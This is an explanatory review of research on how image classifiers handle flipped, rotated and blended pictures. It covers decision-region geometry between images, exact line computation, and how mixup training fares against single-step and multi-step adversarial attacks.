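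Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, found that the index rises through the layers of VGG-16, a CNN closely related to VGG19. A copy with random weights didn't show this rise, so it comes from training and not from the architecture alone. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, measured the index in the second-to-last layer of 32 networks and found it was positive in all of them. They included CNNs and vision transformers, networks trained on objects, scenes or faces, and networks trained without labels. Plain vision transformers came closest to the value measured in brains.

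This shows that the preference for left-right mirror images is widespread, but not where it comes from. Flip augmentation would shrink d_H and leave d_V unchanged, and so would training on images in which objects face both left and right. A positive index also doesn't mean that the label changes, because a vertical flip can be twice as far from the original as a horizontal one and still lie in the same decision region.

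### People and objects in unusual poses

People can usually name the object in an upside-down photograph. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and networks on a related but harder task. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object from the ImageNet classes, each upright and in 180 random rotations. Unlike flipping a photograph, rotating a model changes the viewpoint. When a violin points toward the viewer, most of it is hidden, and flipping or rotating the image can't reveal the hidden parts.

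The researchers used a CNN called EfficientNet to help select the pictures. For each object, they chose one unusual pose that EfficientNet recognised and, where they could find one, another that it got wrong. The final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 easier unusual poses and 45 harder ones. Each picture came with two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing would score 50%.

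Twenty-four people took the test twice. In the first round they saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares that interrupts further processing in the brain. In the second round they saw the same pictures for as long as they liked, about two seconds on average. Five large vision networks, among them the CNNs ConvNeXt and SWAG-RegNetY, chose between the same pairs of labels:

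| Viewers | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people lost no accuracy on unusual poses, while the networks lost more than 30 points. The best of the five networks, SWAG-RegNetY, reached only 70.1%. The networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were tilted by just 10 degrees, so the use of computer-generated pictures does not by itself explain the drop.

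The choice of pictures exaggerates the gap. The five networks scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet recognised and 54.2%, close to guessing, on those it got wrong. The second group makes up almost half of the unusual poses in the test, although EfficientNet fails on only 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by that rate would raise the networks' average to about 76%. This estimate is rough because the researchers didn't pick poses at random within each group, but it is still far below the human score. People also had an advantage in the second round because they saw the two labels while looking at the picture and could reconsider what they saw. An ordinary classifier doesn't receive the two labels when it calculates its scores.

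Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy to the level of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues then asked whether hurried people and networks also fail on the same pictures. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of pictures by chance (49% both right and 9% both wrong), so the comparison counts only agreement beyond that. By this measure, the networks' errors resembled one another much more than they resembled human errors. The networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. Hurried people had trouble with jellyfish, which can look like lampshades, but the networks got those right. The researchers suspect that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details.

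### Vision-language models

The study also tested vision-language models, which are given a picture and a written question and reply in words. Their scores on unusual poses varied widely. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7%, about as good as people with unlimited time, and GPT-4o reached 84.8%. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, which is worse than guessing, though the scoring counted any reply outside the two labels as wrong. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a model able to read both labels can check the picture against each, or that Gemini's training data was different, but they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

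Newer models of this kind still have trouble with flips. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine of them on altered pictures, keeping the questions and official answers unchanged. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, where most answers depend on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires specialist knowledge and reasoning.

| Test and transformation | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss of accuracy, points |
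|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, vertical flip | 12.4% | 2.0% | 10.3 |
| MMBench, horizontal flip | 9.0% | 1.9% | 6.9 |
| MMMU-Pro, vertical flip | 8.3% | 4.1% | 4.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, horizontal flip | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.6 |

Percentages are shares of all questions, averaged over the nine models except where given by model. On MMBench, the vertical flip turned roughly 10 to 15% of answers from right to wrong, depending on the model, with a high of 15.7% for InternVL3.5-4B. The flip lowered average accuracy more than all but three of 42 other kinds of damage at their highest setting, which included heavy noise and blur. Removing the picture lowered accuracy on MMBench by 46.7 points, so the flip took away more than a fifth of the accuracy the models gained from having the picture. On MMMU-Pro, removing the picture lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points, so the models had less to lose from a flip.

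Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly biased toward pictures that are the right way up. That is probably right, but the losses include some answers that arguably should have changed. A vertical flip reverses which of two objects is higher, and either flip makes writing hard to read. Horizontal flips barely affect the classification of ordinary objects, so the large loss they cause here suggests that questions about position or text contribute. The 3.4-point difference between the two flips on MMBench may therefore reflect the effect of orientation better than the full 10.3-point loss.

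These results also can't be treated as results for CNNs, because most vision-language models process images with a vision transformer, and a language model produces the answer. The nine models have 4 to 30 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

### Turning the picture back before classifying it

One remedy is to add rotated or vertically flipped copies to the training set. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and turn each picture to its most typical orientation before classifying it. FoCAL, a version of this by Singhal and colleagues, makes eight copies of the picture, rotated 45 degrees apart, and gives each an energy score, which is low for typical pictures. It then passes the copy with the lowest energy to the classifier.

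FoCAL computes the copy's energy with two networks, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, both trained on very large collections of pictures from the internet. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a written description, and the first part of the energy is low when one class name matches the copy much better than the average name does. Stable Diffusion generates pictures by removing noise step by step. For the second part, FoCAL adds random noise to the copy and measures how badly Stable Diffusion predicts that noise. The error tends to be small for pictures like those Stable Diffusion was trained on, and most of those are upright, a tendency Singhal and colleagues call "photographer's bias".

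The procedure makes any classifier invariant to the eight rotations, apart from losses at the cropped corners. Rotating the photograph by any of these angles only changes the order of the eight copies, so FoCAL always picks the same one, though it may be sideways rather than upright. Handwritten digits show a further limit, since no procedure can tell an upside-down 6 from a 9.

Singhal and colleagues applied FoCAL to three networks and also measured how well each would do if someone turned every photograph back by exactly the right angle:

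| Network | Upright, without / with FoCAL | Rotated, without / with FoCAL | Rotated, turned back perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% / 64.4% | 49.0% / 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% / 72.7% | 58.8% / 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% / 75.2% | 67.0% / 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL raises ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.4 points on rotated photographs but lowers it by 8.9 points on upright ones, because it sometimes turns photographs that were already upright. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the photographs are at random angles. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. FoCAL might help a robot that often tips over, but someone sorting holiday pictures would do better without it.

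The method is also slow, since every photograph needs eight energy calculations. A faster version might first check whether the photograph is upright and, if so, leave it unchanged. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues could tell upright from rotated pictures with 95% accuracy by comparing each picture with copies rotated 90 degrees in either direction. They tested rotations, but the method should also help with vertical flips, because rotating a vertically flipped photograph by 180 degrees produces an ordinary mirror image, which flip augmentation has already prepared the classifier for.

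### Failure to learn the object, or upright training

A network that misses an upside-down truck may have learned only that certain patterns tend to appear in certain places, rather than what a truck is. The stretcher classified as a matchstick fits this view. So does the human score of 98.9%, which people achieved even though they don't often see stretchers from strange angles either.

Ignoring orientation would not have helped the network classify its training photographs, and using it could help, because wheels, for example, are nearly always at the bottom. Unusual orientations also affect people, mostly by slowing them down. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur in which people took longer to name a sketched object the further it was turned from upright. People may be mentally turning the object back, as FoCAL does with pixels, but they could also be using the extra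 time to gather more detail. An ordinary CNN makes one pass through its layers and can't spend longer on a difficult picture.

For flat photographs, the second explanation has better support. FoCAL recovers more than half of the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses to rotation without changing any of the network's weights, so the network must already be able to recognise many of these objects and lack only a way to determine which way up they are. Failures on unusual three-dimensional poses are harder to explain this way. Networks trained on rotated pictures handle rotations of the flat image well, as Ollikka and colleagues report from earlier work, but still do badly when the object itself turns away from the camera.

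## Straight lines between two images with the same label

A flip or a rotation gives an experimenter one new picture per photograph. Two photographs give a whole line of them, the blends x(t) = (1 - t)x0 + t x1, and the network has a label for every one. If it labels both photographs "puma", does it also label every blend of them "puma"? A person would probably accept a double exposure of two pumas as "puma", but a network trained on ordinary photographs has never processed one. (Lines between photographs with different labels raise other questions, since the label has to change somewhere along them.)

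### A linear classifier never leaves the region

For the simplest kind of classifier, in which every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the answer is always yes. Let m(x) be the puma logit minus the logit of some other class, say lynx. The difference of two weighted sums is another weighted sum, so m(x) = w·x + b for some weights w and constant b. On a blend this gives

```
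m(x(t)) = w·((1 - t)x0 + t x1) + b
        = (1 - t)(w·x0 + b) + t(w·x1 + b)
        = (1 - t)m(x0) + t m(x1)
```

The constant b can be split this way because 1 - t and t add up to 1. Both photographs have the label "puma", so m(x0) and m(x1) are positive, and so is their weighted average. If puma leads by 2 on x0 and by 1 on x1, it leads by 1.75 at t = 0.25 and by 1.5 at the midpoint. The same calculation works against every other class, so "puma" has the highest score at every t.

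The points where puma scores higher than lynx form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On ImageNet, the puma region is the overlap of 999 such half-spaces, one for each other class. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any overlap of convex sets, so the puma region is convex.

A single blend with a different label therefore proves that the logits are not linear in the pixels. The reverse doesn't follow, since a non-linear network may happen to keep its label on every line that anyone tries. Two ReLUs are enough to break a region apart. Let a "picture" be one pixel x between 0 and 10, let the puma logit be ReLU(3 - x) + ReLU(x - 7), and let the lynx logit always be 1:

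```
x       0   1   2   3   5   7   8   9   10
puma    3   2   1   0   0   0   1   2   3
lynx    1   1   1   1   1   1   1   1   1
```

A classifier for one-pixel images might output "puma" for pixel values below 2, "lynx" between 2 and 8, and "puma" again above 8. Any path from the lower puma range to the upper one must cross the lynx range. A photograph has thousands of dimensions, so a bent path between two puma images may stay inside the puma region even when the straight line leaves it.

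### Searching for a path

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for such paths in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Their search works as follows:

1. Take the midpoint of the two images. If it has the wrong label, find the smallest change to its pixels that restores the right one, and apply it.
2. Draw straight lines from the midpoint to each of the two images and classify a sample of blends along them.
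3. If every sampled blend has the right label, stop. Otherwise repeat the procedure on each of the two lines.

Fawzi and colleagues tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. One image in each pair was a validation photograph. Depending on the setting, the other was a second photograph with the same predicted label, a photograph of something else altered to receive that label, or random noise altered to receive it. The search found a path for every pair, and the paths were roughly straight. They conclude that each class has one large connected region rather than many separate ones.

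The repair in step 1 makes the search's success less surprising. It restores a blend's right label by making the same kind of change that Szegedy and colleagues used to give photographs a wrong one. If a small change can move almost any picture into almost any region, the search will rarely get stuck, so a region can be connected even when the network is easy to attack.

Blends without repairs are a harder test. Using networks trained on ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues took random weighted averages of images with the same predicted label and checked whether each average kept that label. About 80% of the averages of two images did, but most averages of five or more did not. A convex region contains every weighted average of its points, so the regions of images that share a predicted label are not convex.

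The 80% is the share of points that fall inside the region, so it doesn't determine how many lines stay inside for their whole length. The share of lines that do could be anywhere from 0%, if every line spent a fifth of its length outside, to about 80%, if one line in five were outside for nearly its whole length and the rest stayed inside. One line that Fawzi and colleagues illustrate passes through four other regions.

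### How a long line can avoid sensitive directions

A tiny adversarial perturbation changes the label a classifier gives an image. A straight line between two photographs with the same label is far longer, but the classifier gives most points on it that label. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the change, and they tested this on two small CNNs, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10.

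Near a typical photograph, the decision boundary of these networks is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the 200 that these images had most in common. When they added noise to other images, noise confined to these 200 directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than equally strong noise that avoided them.

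Any change to a picture can be split into a part that lies within the 200 directions and a part perpendicular to all of them. The table gives the length of the first part divided by the length of the whole change:

| Change to the picture | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Very small shift of the picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

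The figure for random noise matches the geometric prediction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a change to a CIFAR-10 image is the sum of its squared lengths in 3,072 perpendicular directions. Random noise is spread evenly across these directions on average, so the chosen 200 contain 200/3,072, or 6.5%, of its squared length. The predicted figure is the square root of 0.065, or 0.255. Squaring LeNet's other figures gives 41% of the squared length for an adversarial perturbation and 1% for the difference between two images.

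Blending moves a picture less in the sensitive directions, per unit of distance, than random noise does. A likely reason is that the most curved directions look like small patches of stripes, whereas two photographs differ mostly in broad areas of light, dark and colour.

Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the line between two images is much longer than an adversarial perturbation. Suppose the images are 10 units apart and the perturbation is 0.2 units long. The full line then covers 10 × 0.10 = 1 unit within the sensitive directions, and the perturbation only 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13. An attack also picks the combination of directions that leads to the boundary, while the same amount of movement in another combination may lead away from it. The images in this comparison were also random pairs, most of which would have different labels. The table helps explain why blending is an inefficient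 way to change a label, but not why pairs with the same label so often keep theirs.

### Counting whole lines

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10. The network classified 84% of its test images correctly. They then followed the straight line between each pair of correctly classified test ships, and the label stayed "ship" all the way on 89% of the lines. If the network was also right on 84% of the 1,000 test ships, the experiment covered roughly 350,000 lines.

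The network had twelve fully connected hidden layers and was not a CNN. Its input was a list of 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise the coarse and fine structure of a picture. Computing these coefficients is a linear operation, so blending the coefficients of two pictures gives the coefficients of the blended picture, and the lines correspond to blended pictures. But the input omits much of the fine detail, and with only two classes, a line can leave the ship region only by entering the plane region. In an ImageNet network, it could enter the region of any of 999 other labels. These differences may well explain why the share of lines that stayed entirely within their class, 89%, is higher than Fawzi and colleagues' figure allows for ImageNet.

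Even the ship with the fewest unbroken lines had them to 220 other ships, and a chain of such lines connected every pair. This supports a connected region, at least as far as the test ships are concerned. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary take it as a sign that the region is also star-shaped, meaning that straight lines from some central point to every other point in the region stay inside it, but chains don't establish that. In a region shaped like the letter U, chains of straight lines connect every pair of points, but no single point has straight lines to both tips that stay inside.

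A more relevant network, though with a very small sample, appears in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023), in which Gu and Borovykh took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, trained it further on CIFAR-10, and tested 25 pairs of images from the same class. They blended the pixels, and also blended the numbers that the network computes from each image at an early layer and at the last one. In order of depth (their own table puts the last layer in the middle), the results were:

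| What they blended | Straight line keeps the label | Only a bent path found |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 19 | 6 |
| First hidden layer | 14 | 11 |
| Last layer | 25 | 0 |

Blending two images at a hidden layer differs from blending their pixels because of the ReLUs in between. If a filter outputs -1 on one image and +1 on the other, the values after the ReLU are 0 and 1, and their midpoint is 0.5. Blending the pixels equally would instead give a filter output of 0, which the ReLU leaves at 0. The midpoint at a hidden layer may therefore not match any image.

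The perfect score at the last layer may come from the network's structure rather than its training, though Gu and Borovykh connect it with the idea that deep layers disentangle the classes. In a standard ResNet-50, only weighted sums come after that layer. If their network has the same structure, the convexity argument applies, and every pair of images with the same predicted label must pass, even if the network is untrained. The other two rows are real findings, but 25 pairs are too few to establish much. A share of 19 in 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 89%, and 14 in 25 with about 37% to 73%, so the apparent dip at the first hidden layer may be chance.

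When the straight line between two images failed, Gu and Borovykh looked for a bent path with the nudged elastic band method, which chemists use to find the easiest route for a reaction. The method places points along the straight line and moves each one to raise the probability of the right class, while simulated springs keep the points evenly spaced. It found a path for every pair, usually after very few steps, and the repaired images looked much like the blends that had failed.

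### Confidence along the line

The predicted label can stay the same while the network's confidence in it drops sharply. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore tracked the loss instead of the label. The loss is -ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the class. It is 0 when p = 100%, 0.69 when p = 50% and 2.3 when p = 10%.

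The experiment used GoogLeNet, a CNN from 2014, and five pairs of validation photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. GoogLeNet classified 250 blends along the line between each pair. The height of the barrier between two photographs is the highest loss along their line minus the higher of the two photographs' own losses. For comparison, the experiment also measured 5,000 lines from a real photograph of one class to a photograph of another class that had been altered to receive the same label as the first.

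| Pair | Median barrier | Median highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two real photographs | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| Real photograph and adversarial one | 5.30 | 5.99 |

A barrier of 0.47 multiplies the probability by e^-0.47, or about 0.63, which would lower it from 80% to 50%. A barrier of 5.30 would lower it from 80% to 0.4%.

These numbers can't be converted into a label change rate. A highest loss of 1.79 means the label's probability fell to 17%, which may or may not be the largest among 1,000 classes. Vrabel and colleagues also paired photographs by their true class, not by the network's prediction. For the real pairs, the average loss of the worse photograph was 1.27, a probability of about 28%, so the network had probably misclassified some of the photographs before any blending.

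To get around a barrier, they take the blend with the highest loss and adjust its pixels until the loss is low, allowing only changes perpendicular to the line. Two straight segments then connect the adjusted picture to the originals. For real photographs that the network classified with near certainty, one adjustment was usually enough to keep the loss below 0.001 (a probability above 99.9%) along the whole path. This is stricter than the requirement used by Fawzi and colleagues, which was only that the right class score highest. The adjustment changed no pixel by more than about 1 to 5% of the brightest value in the picture. Paths to adversarial photographs also existed, but they needed more bends.

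The loss stayed at exactly zero along an entire straight line only in simple networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset in which Vrabel and colleagues suspect that some test images also appear in the training set. Vision transformers trained with heavy augmentation and regularisation never had a loss below about 0.05 on a validation photograph, so the 0.001 limit can't apply to them. In a few trials, their paths typically needed three or more segments.

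The difference in barrier height can be used to detect adversarial images. Vrabel and colleagues blended each incoming image with a reference image of its predicted class and trained a simple classifier on the shape of the resulting loss curve. On CIFAR-10, this detector was right 93.7% of the time for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and 69.8% for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step. They didn't test it against attackers who know about the detector, and such attackers have defeated most detectors of this kind.

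Vrabel and colleagues claim that regions can be connected even without training. In an untrained ResNet-18 with random weights, they generated two inputs with almost zero loss for the same class and connected them with four straight segments. They explain this with percolation theory, originally a mathematical description of porous materials. The space of images can be divided into tiny cubes, each with, say, a 1% chance of having a given output. A cube has only four neighbours in two dimensions, so a matching one is rare, but it has 6,144 in 3,072 dimensions. About 61 of those match, so a path can continue from nearly any cube. Vrabel and colleagues offer this argument as a conjecture with a proof sketch because it treats the cubes as independent, although neighbouring images get similar outputs. If it is right, the connected regions that Fawzi and colleagues found are little evidence of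 what a network has learned, and the straightness of the paths would be more informative.

### Loops and holes

A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and trying to fill the loop with a surface that stays inside the region, which is impossible if the loop surrounds a hole.

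The first attempt is a patch made of plain blends of all four images. A program classifies a grid of at least 129 by 129 of them. If any has the wrong label, it cuts the patch into quarters, repairs the new corner images that are off-label, and tries again with each quarter. It also accepts a patch, without looking inside, once all four corners have the right label and differ from one another by no more than half a grey level per pixel on average. (Pixel values run from 0 to 255.)

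The program filled all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks. The share for which the first patch of plain blends was good enough varied widely:

| Network | First patch accepted |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 38.6% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 41.5% |

The three newer designs do best, but each network was tested on its own selection of images, so the ranking may partly reflect those selections. The shares are low because a patch fails if even one of its thousands of blends is misclassified. On two CNNs trained on CIFAR-100, 82% of the points in the first patch had the right label, close to the 80% reported by Fawzi and colleagues. In a smaller sample from the same two networks, only 4% of the patches had the right label at every point.

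The test could have missed small holes. Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region with a hole of known size, and the program correctly failed to fill the loop around it when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more. At a quarter of a grey level or less, the program missed the hole and accepted the surface. They also checked two finished surfaces more closely and found that 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all 6 inside patches the program had accepted because they were small.

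A region without holes in this sense can still contain adversarial pockets. In a block of cheese, a tunnel that runs right through the block counts as a hole because a loop of string around it can't slip off, while a bubble doesn't count because the loop can slip around it. The pockets that Szegedy and colleagues describe could be like bubbles, and a region could contain any number of them and still have no holes in this sense.

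Untrained networks did much worse. Swaminathan and Akgün first had to adjust them, because an untrained network gave all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images the same label. They subtracted each logit's average over the test images, which spread the predictions over many classes. The program then filled 877 of 1,520 loops, compared with all 2,000 for the trained networks, and only 7% of the points in the first patch had the right label.

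This is compatible with the claim that untrained networks also have connected regions, because a connected region can have holes. The 643 failures don't prove that there are holes, since the program only reached its limit on subdivisions. Both studies find that routes within a region are simpler after training, but the adjustment to the logits makes it hard to say how much of the difference here is due to training alone.

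### What lies between the samples

All of these experiments classify a finite number of blends. With 250 evenly spaced steps, an experiment can miss a stretch of the wrong label shorter than 0.4% of the line. Finer sampling can only reveal more breaks, so the shares of unbroken lines reported by Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (89%) and by Gu and Borovykh (19 in 25) are upper limits for the lines they tested. The 80% reported by Fawzi and colleagues is an average over random points and does not have this bias.

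A limit on how fast the logits can change makes it possible to choose a safe spacing between samples. Suppose the top class's lead over its nearest rival can't change by more than L per unit of distance. If a class leads by m1 at one sample and m2 at the next, a distance h away, it also leads everywhere between them as long as m1 + m2 is greater than L × h. With leads of 2 at both samples and L = 50, any spacing below 0.08 is safe. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend choosing the spacing by this kind of limit, known as a Lipschitz constant. The easy way to calculate one is to multiply the largest amplification that each layer can produce, but for a deep network the result is usually far too high and would require an impractical number of samples.

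*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows how to calculate the output of many CNNs at every point of a line, which makes sampling unnecessary. The method, ExactLine, uses the fact that a ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the logits change linearly with t, so it is enough to find the switching points.

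In the one-pixel example above, let t run from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 10. A ReLU whose input goes from q at the start of the line to r at the end switches at t = q/(q - r), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. The input 3 - x goes from 3 to -7 and switches at 3/10 = 0.3. The input x - 7 goes from -7 to 3 and switches at 0.7. Only four points need classifying:

```
t              0     0.3    0.7    1
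puma logit     3     0      0      3
lynx logit     1     1      1      1
puma's lead    2     -1     -1     2
```

The lead changes linearly between neighbouring points, so it reaches zero at t = 0.2, two thirds of the way from 0 to 0.3, and again at t = 0.8. The label changes at exactly these two values of t.

In a deep network, the method repeats this step at every layer. Within each piece, the first layer's outputs move along a straight line, so the method can find where the next layer's ReLUs switch and cut the piece there. Max pooling also adds a cut wherever a different number becomes the largest in its block, but convolutions add none because they are linear. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows as d^l for l layers of d ReLUs each. In practice, most ReLUs never switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the calculation often takes seconds for networks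 with more than 60,000 units.

They found that sampling can miss important changes in a network's behavior. They tested a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, along a line of situations that differed only in the distance of the other aircraft. The exact calculation revealed a stretch of "strong left" inside a region where the samples all gave "weak left". They also examined CIFAR-10 networks along the line from an all-black picture to each test image. Integrated gradients, a popular method of explaining predictions, adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along this line. With the recommended number of samples, the totals were off by 25 to 45% on average.

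Exact calculation would take much longer for ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50, which have millions of units. It can't be used for ConvNeXt or standard vision transformers, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs and so have no straight pieces to find.

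## Blends of two different objects

As a photograph of a cat is gradually blended into one of a truck, the label has to change somewhere. Near the midpoint, "cat", "truck" and an even split between the two are all defensible outputs. Some classifiers output "frog" instead. Even the simplest kind of classifier can do this, so it is not necessarily a malfunction.

### A third label at the midpoint

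Suppose that the cat logit is 4 on the first photograph and 0 on the second, and that the truck logit is 0 on the first and 4 on the second. The frog logit is 2.5 on both, perhaps because both have grass in the background. In a linear classifier, the logits on a blend are weighted averages of the logits on the two photographs:

```
t        0     0.25   0.375   0.5    0.625   0.75   1
cat      4     3      2.5     2      1.5     1      0
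truck    0     1      1.5     2      2.5     3      4
frog     2.5   2.5    2.5     2.5    2.5     2.5    2.5
```

The cat logit exceeds the frog logit when 4(1 - t) > 2.5, or t < 0.375. The truck logit exceeds the frog logit when 4t > 2.5, or t > 0.625. Between these values, for a quarter of the line, the label is "frog", although neither photograph shows one. At the midpoint, blending has halved the cat and truck logits but left the frog logit unchanged, because it is the same for both photographs. The probability of "frog" rises from 18% at either end to 45% in the middle, where cat and truck have 27% each.

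A third label therefore does not prove that a network is erratic, or even non-linear. The order of the labels can be better evidence of non-linearity. The regions of a linear classifier are convex. Each label can then occupy only one unbroken stretch of the line, so a sequence such as cat, frog, cat, truck rules out a linear classifier.

### Counting misses, and training on blends

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted a prediction as a "miss" if it matched neither source image's class. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on blends, a method they named mixup. The mixup network had fewer misses. Its gradient, the rate at which its output changes with the pixels, was also smaller between the images. They published both results only as curves.

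Mixup blends the labels in the same proportion as the pixels. A picture that is 75% cat and 25% truck gets the label "75% cat, 25% truck", and the loss becomes a weighted average of the losses for the two classes:

```
loss = -(1 - t) ln p(cat) - t ln p(truck)
```

At t = 0.25, this loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives cat 75% and truck 25%. If the network gives cat 99% and truck 0.5%, the loss is 1.33. At the midpoint, the lowest possible loss is 0.69, but the classifier in the frog example has a loss of 1.29 because it gives "frog" some of the probability that should go to the two classes in the blend.

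Ordinary training sets no target for blends, so a network can jump from one label to another partway between two photographs without increasing its training loss. Mixup sets a target at every t, and that target changes by only one percentage point when t changes by 0.01. A sudden jump would therefore leave the prediction far from the target on at least one side of the jump.

The training program draws t at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With α = 0.2, one of the settings used for ImageNet, one photograph makes up more than 90% of the blend about two thirds of the time.

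Blending the pictures brought almost no benefit unless the labels were blended too. With each method at its better setting, the CIFAR-10 test error was 5.18% for ordinary training and 4.24% for mixup, which blends both. When Zhang and colleagues blended the pictures but gave each blend only the label of the nearer photograph, the error was 5.17%.

The linearity between images often attributed to mixup applies to a network's probabilities, not its logits, as Mensink and Mettes (2023) point out in *Infinite Class Mixup*. To give cat a probability of 1 - t and truck a probability of t, the network has to make cat's logit exceed truck's by ln((1 - t)/t). This gap is 0 at the midpoint, 1.10 at t = 0.25 and 2.20 at t = 0.1, and it grows without limit as t approaches 0.

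*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example of the smoothing. The input is a single number, -1 or 1, and the label is positive in a quarter of the cases at -1 and three quarters at 1. A logistic curve trained the ordinary way matches both shares exactly. At 0.5, the curve gives 63.4%, while the blended labels average 62.5%. The curve is slightly too steep between the data points, so mixup reduces its slope.

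Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derive a more general version of this result. They show that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus three extra terms, which depend on the slope and curvature of the network's score f at each training image x. With two classes and the usual loss, one of these terms is proportional to the average, over x and other training images r, of

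```
p(1 - p) (∇f(x)·(r - x))²
```

The expression in the outer brackets is how much the score would change from x to r if the slope stayed the same as at x. If p stays the same, halving the slope in the direction of other images cuts this penalty to a quarter. The paper also proves, for a linear model with two classes, that minimising the approximate mixup loss limits the damage from small adversarial changes. Attacks of that size usually take a single step, and the paper leaves multi-step attacks to future work.

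### Mixup against weak and strong attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the whole image in a single step. A multi-step attack makes a series of smaller changes and recalculates the direction of change each time, so it is a stronger test. In the original mixup experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried both attacks on ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, allowing each pixel to change by at most 4. They also tested the networks on attack images they had made for a separate network.

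| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| One step, aimed at the tested network | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| Ten steps, aimed at the tested network | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| One step, aimed at another network | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Ten steps, aimed at another network | 57.3% | 40.9% |

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" concludes from a one-step attack that mixup makes the network 2.7 times more robust, since the network trained with mixup classifies 24.8% of the attacked images correctly and the ordinary one 9.3%. With a ten-step attack, those figures fall to 0.4% and 0.1%. Mixup does help when the attacker works from a different network, but it offers almost no protection when the attacker has the network itself.

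Later experiments agree. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which blends the numbers at hidden layers as well as the pixels, reports that plain mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 36% to 72% in one comparison. That is higher than the 56% listed for a network trained on multi-step attacks, so a ranking based on FGSM alone would put mixup ahead of a method designed for defence. Even the hidden-layer version did not significantly improve accuracy against projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack. In *Teach me how to Interpolate a Myriad of Embeddings* (2022), networks trained with plain mixup had errors of 67 to 89% under FGSM and more than 99% under PGD.

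According to *Manifold Mixup*, the weakness arises because blending covers only the directions that lead from one training image to another, while an attacker can move in any direction. The formula above has the same limitation, because a steep slope at right angles to every r - x adds nothing to the penalty.

Researchers have also combined mixup with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Adversarial training makes a network more robust but usually less accurate on normal photographs, and *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) adds mixup to recover some of that accuracy. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) tested its own version of this combination with stronger attacks, and a wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 45.0% under 10 steps of PGD to 36.4% under 1,000. With the method the paper proposes, accuracy fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%, though it was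 slightly lower than the combination's on unattacked images.

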